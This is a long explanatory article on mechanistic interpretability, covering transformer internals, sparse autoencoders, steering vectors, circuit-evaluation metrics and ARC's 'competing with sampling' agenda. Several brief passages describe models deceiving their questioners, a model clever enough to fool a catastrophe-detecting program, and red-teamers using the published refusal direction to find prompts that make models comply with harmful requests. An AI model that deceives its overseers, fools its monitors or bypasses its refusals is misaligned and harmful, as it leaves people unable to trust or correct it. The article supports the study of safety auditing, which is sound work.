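# Can mechanistic interpretability explain how language models behave, and what would count as success?

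## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what has it promised?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts and computations of neural networks to find causal explanations for what the networks do. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a model's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to answer. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough, and nobody needs to know how the weights produce those outputs.

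A model can give correct outputs for the wrong reasons. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing the models on similar photographs would not expose the problem. A black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, would find it only if someone happened to try a photograph of a fish with no fingers in view. A white-box method, which uses the model's weights or activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input), could in principle detect the reliance on fingers directly.

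### How a transformer predicts the next word

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, each list has 1,600 numbers. The model predicts the next word from the list at the last token, "of".

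At the start this list holds nothing about Italy. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the two steps in this form, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Because the layers only add, the final list equals the original embedding plus the sum of what each part of the network added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed.

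The attention step moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three shorter lists per token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at "of" with the keys at "of" and every earlier token, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "of". If a head puts most of its weight on "Colosseum", information about the Colosseum arrives at the last position.

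The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix to get a much longer list, then applies a simple function, which in the original design sets every negative entry to zero. It then multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve facts, so the step from the Colosseum to Rome could plausibly happen there. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "of" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities, where "Rome" should get the highest.

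### Features and superposition

Researchers can record every number in this process, but finding out what the numbers mean is hard. It would be easier if each neuron stood for one concept. Some neurons come close, but many respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

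Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, and many researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activations, not a single neuron. They measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. Treating features as single directions is an approximation, since Bereska and Gavves describe language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction captures.

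If features are directions, a network can represent more of them than it has neurons. This is the superposition hypothesis. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features in almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are active at once. In a small demonstration, a network compresses five features into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all five. When every feature is usually present, the network stores only some of them, and it stores more as the features become rarer. Researchers still dispute whether superposition explains why single neurons in real language models respond to several unrelated features.

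The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, trained to approximate an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary: x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … The training penalises the squared error of this reconstruction, plus a multiple of the total size of the coefficients a. The second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so each activation uses only a few directions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features this way in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei adds that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them.

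### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. In one case, they tried to recover the positions of the pieces from a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, did not work when the squares were labeled "black" and "white", but it worked when they were labeled "own piece" and "opponent's piece". The result of probing therefore depends on whether the labels match how the model represents the property. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is in the activations, and the model may not use it.

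Researchers find out what the model uses by intervening on its parts. In ablation, they remove a part's contribution, or replace it with an average, and see what changes. In the Colosseum example, they could replace the output of one attention head with its average over many other texts. If the probability of "Rome" falls sharply, the head mattered. No change would be weaker evidence that the head didn't matter, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

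Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In Bereska and Gavves's example, the researcher runs the model on a text about the Colosseum and saves the activations, then runs it on a matching text about the Eiffel Tower, which yields "Paris". The researcher then runs the Eiffel Tower text again, overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the prediction changes to "Rome", that activation was sufficient to carry the location. Copying in the opposite direction, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, tests whether the activation is necessary. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when two activations can each supply "Rome" alone.

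With enough experiments of this kind, researchers can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it.

### What "mechanistic" means

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word "mechanistic" in the research literature. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms in a network's internal representations that explain how the network turns input into output. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's weights or activations qualifies. The other two uses depend on who did the research. Some writers mean any work from one community, which grew up around AI safety, and some now mean all interpretability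 research.

Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in work on image models. The popular method at the time was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an output, and Olah wanted to distinguish the tracing of circuits from this method. In 2021 a group at Anthropic defined the field as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer recovers source code from a compiled program. When this community moved to language models, other researchers had been probing such models and analysing their neurons since about 2016 without calling the work mechanistic.

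"Mechanistic" has a narrow technical sense here. Barez and colleagues require the work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through intervention. Some researchers are stricter and require the complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the account of "ABABA" would fail because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The choice of definition affects how to judge results. A probe that detects lies is a success for white-box methods, but it doesn't explain the lying until someone tests how the model uses the information the probe found.

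### The three promises

Bereska and Gavves group the benefits of mechanistic interpretability under "understanding, control, alignment", and most of what its advocates have claimed fits one of these categories.

They describe an ambitious field that aims to specify a network's computation completely, "potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode". Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by its uses. For them, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control. This standard is much easier to meet, because achieving any one of these goals is enough. An engineer might use knowledge of one small circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour while nearly all of the network remained unexplained. Neither definition settles which tests an explanation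 has to pass.

The promise of controlling models with little effort comes from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Turner and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They scaled the difference and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. At the layer where it worked best, a vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Turner and colleagues called the method "lightweight" because it needs no training and works from a single pair of prompts, though they had to search for a good layer and strength.

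An added direction like this is called a steering vector, and other researchers soon made similar claims for the approach. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used a direction associated with factually correct statements to make answers more truthful. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) promised "simple yet effective solutions" for understanding and controlling models, and extended the idea to honesty and power-seeking. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), though it is about the method's failures, acknowledges that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leaves the weights unchanged, and adds little computation when the model runs.

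The alignment promise of interpretability is that it will supplement other ways of making models behave as people intend. The usual methods train a model on human ratings of its outputs and offer few guarantees about situations the training did not cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the study of a model's internals as "complementary" to these methods. Amodei compares it to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether the drug is working. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to deceive or to seek power, retrain it, and scan it again. Asking the model about these tendencies is a poor substitute because a deceptive model would give a deceptive answer.

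In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amodei's essay, published a month later, stated Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei separately bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years. Press coverage tended to inflate the 2027 goal. Gülen (2025), for example, reported it under the headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, but detecting most problems is a more modest goal than decoding a model. It is also hard to check whether the goal has been met, since nobody can count the problems that remain undetected.

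Sharkey and colleagues were more reserved that same year, and wrote that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its goals. They also doubted that it should compete on controlling models, because most of machine learning already works on changing what models do, while hardly anyone else studies how models do it. They thought auditing and monitoring would be a better use of the field's skills. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since shifted from full reverse-engineering towards more immediate safety problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*; Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

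### Why one success does not bring the others

People can steer a model without understanding it. Turner and colleagues did so with a subtraction followed by an addition. They did not need to know which heads and neurons turn the added numbers into affectionate prose, and their experiment does not reveal this. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that makes chat models more or less likely to refuse a request, but other structures that matter just as much to refusal may remain undiscovered.

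Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour. Researchers may correctly identify a mechanism and confirm it by intervention, but still fail to change the behaviour reliably, for instance because other parts of the network take over when researchers suppress the mechanism.

Understanding a model also doesn't make it safe by itself. After the refusal direction was made public, for example, researchers who test models by attacking them used it to search for prompts that kept the activations away from that direction, so that the model would comply with harmful requests. They wanted to find weaknesses, but someone with worse motives could use the same knowledge. People would also still have to decide which answers a model should give, even if they had a complete account of how it computes them.

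Safety can also improve without much understanding. Sharkey and colleagues consider a monitor that cannot distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. It would raise false alarms whenever the model processed a story about a liar, but it could still catch real deception.

The three aims are still related. Bereska and Gavves argue that deeper understanding should make control more reliable, and Sharkey and colleagues treat the success of steering as evidence that models represent some concepts as directions. But Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that researchers typically design a method for either understanding or control and seldom address both. Many studies in the field also assume that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely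 untested". They therefore ask whether each method helps with a real safety task, and whether people could do the task just as well without it.

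## What would show that a model's behaviour has been understood?

An explanation can match everything a model outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. For example, two programs can produce the same sorted list, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by splitting the list in half. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "behavioural faithfulness" for a match between outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" for a match between the explanation's steps and the steps inside the model. Researchers mostly want explanatory faithfulness, but behavioural faithfulness is much easier to measure.

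For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. For example, given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a small model from *Sparse Transformer* (2026) assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. A model-level explanation covers the network that produces this probability, but not any surrounding software that picks words or runs searches. The explanation is ontic if the parts it mentions really exist in the network. It is causal-mechanistic if it follows an unbroken chain of causes from the prompt to "eat", and falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. "The model has learned that hungry people eat" predicts the output correctly, but it isn't mechanistic because it identifies no parts or chain of causes.

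Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness more exactly. An explanation gives intermediate values sᵢ for each layer i, and it is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that these values match the model's activations xᵢ. A copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything, so they also expect an explanation to compress what it describes. Compression isn't enough either, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

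### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

The most common tests apply to circuits. Researchers choose a score m for the behaviour, such as the probability of "eat". They measure it on the full model M, again after ablating everything outside the circuit K, and again after ablating everything. The circuit's faithfulness is then

F(K) = (m(K) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

As a made-up example, suppose the probability of "eat" is 0.98 in the full model, 0.95 with the circuit alone and 0.01 with nothing left. Then F is (0.95 − 0.01) / (0.98 − 0.01), or about 0.97.

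A faithful circuit may still leave out something important. The model could have a backup that also produces "eat" and takes over when the main route fails. Researchers look for such omissions by removing the circuit and applying the same formula to the rest of the model. *Sparse Transformer* calls the result completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In a stricter version, researchers remove the same few parts from both the circuit and the full model, check that the two still behave alike, and repeat this for many choices of parts.

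Minimality requires the circuit to contain only the parts it needs. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, measures minimality by counting the connections the circuit keeps. A larger circuit usually reproduces the behaviour better, so circuits can be compared on size only when they are about equally faithful.

An explanation can easily do well on any one of these scores alone. The whole model, for example, gets a perfect score for faithfulness. Removing all the token embeddings would destroy the prediction of "eat" along with every other prediction, so a collapse after removal doesn't show that the removed parts are specific to the behaviour. The number of parts depends on how the model is divided, since ten MLP layers make a shorter list than two hundred neurons but cover far more computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues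 that complexity is harder to measure than faithfulness because it depends on what the reader already finds simple.

Even together, the scores can mislead when a program has searched for a circuit that scores well. *MechRL* treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which the program finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. It therefore also checks whether the circuit contains the parts that people had already identified for the behaviour, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does badly. A random circuit is easy to beat, and the comparison with earlier human work is more informative. However, that comparison is possible only for the few behaviours that people have already analysed, and it assumes their analysis was correct.

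A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits in GPT-2 for working out which person in a sentence receives something. A circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A score below zero means the circuit does worse than the baseline. A circuit found on a variant with filler text scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. A single score on a single template therefore gives little evidence about whether someone has found the mechanism for the task as people would describe it.

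Researchers also measure faithfulness in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a broad class of measures with one scheme. Each measure selects a set of comparisons between the explanation and the model, scores each comparison, and combines the scores into one number. Most take the average, while others take the correlation between predicted and observed responses. These choices can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose three interventions have true effects of 1, 2 and 3. One explanation predicts 1, 3 and 2, and a second predicts 4, 5 and 6. The second ranks higher by correlation (1 against 0.5), but the first ranks higher by average error (0.67 against 3).

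### Testing claims about what the parts compute

A circuit is a list of parts and connections, and the scores above don't test any claim about what each part does. Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such claims. Suppose the hypothesis is that one attention head carries the information that someone is hungry to the last token, and that later layers use only this information to predict "eat". The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a different sentence about a hungry character. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should make no difference. For parts the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the researcher can swap in outputs from any sentence. The researcher works backwards through the network, making every swap the hypothesis permits, then compares the average loss with the original.

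The most cautious hypothesis, that every part of the model depends on every detail of the input, always passes the test because it permits no swaps between different inputs, so nothing changes. The average loss can also hide errors, because some swaps may raise the loss while others lower it. If the test sentences use the word "hungry" to introduce every hungry character, the test can't distinguish a head that detects hunger from one that detects the word.

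In causal abstraction, researchers swap activations between runs in ways that should change the output predictably. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to some of the model's activations. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 7, and copies the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum from the second run into the first. The partial sum is now 6 instead of 5, so the model should answer 10 instead of 9. The score is the share of such swaps for which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

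This is better evidence than matching outputs, because an algorithm that added the last two numbers first would predict different results. But the test is less demanding when the algorithm specifies fewer steps. An algorithm that maps three numbers to their sum with no intermediate steps passes whenever the model can add. A researcher who searches hard enough might also find a spurious match, particularly if they allow complicated ways of reading the partial sum from the activations.

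Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see causal abstraction as a formal version of the idea that detailed and simplified descriptions of the same network can serve different purposes. On this view, a simple algorithm needn't reproduce every activation, but it must correctly predict the effects of changing its own variables. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* similarly treats faithfulness as dependent on which errors matter to the person using the explanation. An explanation checked only on ordinary inputs may match the model's normal behaviour and still fail when someone intervenes on the model.

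### Loss recovered and effective compute

Other explanations, such as sparse autoencoders, cover everything that passes through one point in the network. To test one, researchers substitute its reconstruction for the real activations and measure the model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They often report the loss recovered:

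loss recovered = (L_zero − L_sub) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_sub is the loss with the explanation substituted. L_zero is the loss after zero ablation, which sets the activations at that point to zero.

In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 with the explanation substituted and to 10 with zero ablation. The loss recovered is (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) = 7.8 / 8, or 97.5%, which sounds nearly perfect.

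Effective compute gives a very different impression. This is the amount of training compute that would produce an ordinary model with the same loss as the damaged one. Loss falls more and more slowly as developers spend more on training, so the last few tenths are expensive. Suppose the loss can never fall below 1.7, the irreducible loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose also that the rest, the reducible loss, is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute. The intact model has a reducible loss of 0.3 and the damaged one 0.5, so

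C_effective / C = (0.5 / 0.3)^(−1/0.15) ≈ 0.033

The explanation that recovered 97.5% of the loss leaves a model about as good as one trained with 3% of the compute.

The two numbers differ so much because zero ablation in the middle of a network destroys the model, which makes the denominator of loss recovered very large. With a milder ablation that raised the loss only to 5, the same explanation would recover 93%. Bushnaq complains in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that papers don't always report the baseline, so readers can't work out how good the reconstruction is. A reply in the same discussion gives a plausible case where the ablated, substituted and intact models have losses of 13, 3 and 2, so the replacement recovers about 90% of the loss but still badly damages the model. One real case, according to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is an SAE that reduced GPT-4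 to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Effective compute is the more informative number, but calculating it requires a reliable curve relating compute to loss, and such curves are hard to fit. In the invented example, lowering the irreducible loss from 1.7 to 1.5 would raise the estimate from 3% to about 11%. Comparing different parts of a network is also difficult, because replacing one attention layer's output usually does less damage than replacing the whole residual stream. Researchers should at least report the raw losses so that others can apply their preferred scale.

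Neither measure shows that anyone understands the replacement. Bushnaq points out that the network's own neurons give a perfect reconstruction. An average loss also depends heavily on common, easy predictions. A large model could lose most of its circuits and still predict common words fairly well, while failing on the unusual cases that safety researchers care about. One simple check from the same discussion is to talk to the damaged model for a while and see what it has become worse at.

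### Written explanations and predictions

Many explanations of neurons and features are short pieces of text, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". To test one, researchers ask a person or a language model to use the text to predict how active the neuron or feature will be on each token of new passages. They then compare the predictions with the real activations, often by correlation. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained after the best rescaling. The score can also depend mostly on a few strong activations, which are easy to explain, and hide errors on the many weak ones.

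As with probes, guessing activations accurately doesn't show that the model uses the information in them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use this information, so that removing it harms the model's performance. Researchers must also be able to make the model misrepresent the property, for example by patching in activations that make it treat 2010 as a year between 2000 and 2003. Guessing activations tests only the first criterion.

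A harder test is to replace the model's real activations with the guessed ones and measure how much worse it performs. For one neuron this may prove very little, because most single neurons barely affect the loss and almost any guess would pass. Replacing a whole layer is a more demanding test, since small errors in thousands of neurons add up. Even then, perfect descriptions would specify when each neuron is active, but not which earlier computations activated it.

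People who understand a mechanism should also be able to predict something new. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs, but people can often predict behaviour without knowing any mechanism. Someone who has read thousands of a model's answers can guess many of the next ones, and a network trained to imitate the model may do better. Predictions therefore support an explanation only if these methods could not have made them.

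The most useful test cases are those where rival explanations predict different behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend carefully designed behavioural studies that look for unexpected results in edge cases and for patterns in the model's failures. For example, a model that adds numbers column by column might make more mistakes when it has to carry a digit, while one that had memorised common sums would fail on rare ones.

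Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder to do by imitating the model's ordinary outputs, because those outputs don't show what happens when its parts are changed. Suppose a researcher predicts that removing a particular attention head will change the output from "eat" to "drink". A correct prediction would be weak evidence of understanding if the researcher was extrapolating from the results of removing similar heads. It would be stronger evidence if it followed from the proposed mechanism and involved a combination of parts that nobody had yet changed.

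### Competing with sampling

All the tests so far involve running the model on examples, and a model could behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory), proposes a test aimed at this problem. The test is whether researchers can estimate a model's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as they could by random sampling with the same amount of computing.

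The post illustrates the potential gain with a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds once in a million inputs, and analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the chance of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total. The result depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

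The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such estimates are always possible. For any architecture there should be an estimator G, and for any weights θ a short explanation π, such that G can use π to estimate the model's average output. "Short" means no longer than the list of weights, up to a constant factor. In a first version of the principle, π could simply state the answer and G could repeat it. To prevent this, the researchers split the model's input into a context c and a remainder x, and G has to give the average over x for contexts chosen at random:

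E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

The left side is the average squared error of the estimator G. The right side is the error of sampling with 1/ε² random inputs, and G may take only about as long as running the model on that many inputs. G must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the model's structure rather than generalising from examples.

Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect the model's average output to be anything but zero, but the model outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. The mechanistic estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like these. It can be 1 only if the explanation shows why the output is always 1.

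The principle allows for facts about a model that have no deeper reason. In another of the center's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. The explanation might be that only ten of the bits matter. The estimator can then calculate the 49% by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits, so the coincidence needs no further explanation.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole model or in its parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, that is no reason to assume they are correlated in general. The rule is meant to guard against a model that behaves well only on the inputs people check.

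Researchers have made some progress on simple cases. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output by starting from the known distribution of its inputs and calculating how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and some more complicated statistics. They proved that for wide enough networks of a fixed depth, and when the required error is small enough, this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient. But these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing to explain. The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with the center to improve them.

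Even tiny trained networks are harder to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One with ten parameters finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers. By dividing the possible inputs into regions and comparing a few coefficients in each, the researchers deduced that it fails about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

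Surprise accounting is a stricter test, for full understanding. It counts one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, or more if the fact was unlikely, and adds any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. For a ten-parameter network, the count was 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that were almost equal. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training had to do.

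By the same test, checking every region isn't an explanation in general, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the information in the weights. For a 432-parameter network that handles ten numbers, the researchers worked out what several neurons compute and used this to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. They don't count this as understanding the trained network, because they couldn't match most of its neurons to those in their design or deduce its accuracy as efficiently as sampling can estimate it. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) presents competing with sampling as a practical target on the way to complete understanding.

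It is unclear whether the approach can work for language models. *ARC's research agenda* objects that some facts a model stores, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", are plain regularities with no underlying mechanism. A method that can't tell such facts from derivable structure might spend all its effort on them. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that nobody knows how an explanation should divide its limited capacity between the things it could explain. A later reply there argues that newer versions of the plan, which give the estimator its own computing budget, no longer need to solve this problem. Winer still lists real-world inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, among the things the plan needs a way to handle.

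### Levels of explanation

A researcher could describe the "eat" prediction in terms of matrix multiplications, neurons, features or a short algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. Researchers already know a neural network's implementation completely, but not its algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its computations over learned representations, and that researchers should try to extract it.

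Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and each level has real mechanisms, often nested inside those of the level above. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. For example, detecting deception may require a different division from explaining how a model generalises.

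The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and on the concepts they start with. A guarantee about a dangerous system, for example, needs more precision than a rough attempt at steering. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. The purpose can determine which level to describe and how much error to tolerate, but experiments can still show that a particular attention head doesn't carry information about hunger, whatever the purpose.

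### Does a person have to understand the explanation?

The Alignment Research Center doesn't require people to be able to understand an explanation of a model. Its researchers expect most of the structure in neural networks to be too complex for people to understand, and an explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to answer questions about the model. The researchers describe their approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability.

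Ayonrinde and Jaburi take understanding to mean grasping an accurate explanation. Even with good teaching, external memory and other tools, people might not understand a model that relied on what they call alien concepts, which affect behaviour but can't be translated into human terms. They conjecture that people can understand everything important about how such systems behave, or, in a weaker form, most of it, and call this Explanatory Optimism. They don't argue that it is true, but they say that unless at least the weaker form holds, the field can't succeed in explaining neural networks to people.

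Requiring one person to hold the whole explanation in mind would be too strict. People understand airliners even though no engineer does this, because different engineers understand different parts and how they fit together. But an explanation that people can only query has a serious weakness, because somebody has to know what to ask. The center's plan for estimating the chance of a catastrophe depends on a program that recognises catastrophes, and its researchers acknowledge that a clever enough model could fool such a program. The plan might then give a very accurate estimate of how often the program would report a catastrophe, rather than of how likely a real one is.

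A reasonable standard is that, for any behaviour that matters, a person can follow an account of it at a useful level of detail, pick any step, and get a more detailed account that experiments can check. Machines could store most of the detail and do most of the checking. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao aims to fully understand how neural networks work, which would require such accounts for all of a model's behaviour. An engineer fixing one fault might need them only for a single circuit.

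## How much of a language model's behaviour has been explained so far?

Researchers have explained only a small part of any language model's behaviour, and nobody has a good way to estimate the percentage. The most complete explanations cover tiny networks that each do one arithmetic operation. For real language models, researchers have explained how a model does one narrow task, or how it chose one word in one text, but these explanations leave a lot out.

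### Tiny networks

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm the models had learned.

The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. Its embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle, and later parts combine them using identities from trigonometry, such as

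cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the inputs, and w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. With a single value of k, two wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network needs several values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number at three to eight. The wrong answers that score close to 1 are different for each k, so when the network adds up the scores, the correct answer is well ahead.

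Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and activations, and confirmed it with ablations that removed particular frequencies k instead of particular neurons. They also helped explain grokking, in which these networks first memorise their training examples and then, much later, quite suddenly start to get unseen examples right. They tracked the parts of the algorithm during training and showed that it had been building up gradually before this improvement, and that the network then removed what it had memorised.

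The explanation doesn't cover every network that does modular addition. Researchers later found that different training settings produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the task. Three years on, researchers were still working out exactly how a two-layer network combines its frequencies and why training finds them (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026).

The Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo networks are even smaller, but the center sets a stricter test for explanations of them, which must compete with sampling. Its explanation of the ten-parameter network described earlier passes easily. The largest network the center thinks it "more-or-less" understands has 32 parameters. It finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to avoid checking every region of inputs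 separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

They have not managed this for the network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. They understand some of its parts. One neuron holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. After the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the first holds about 3 and the second about 2. Other neurons track the maximum with one earlier number left out. This is useful because the maximum changes to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out.

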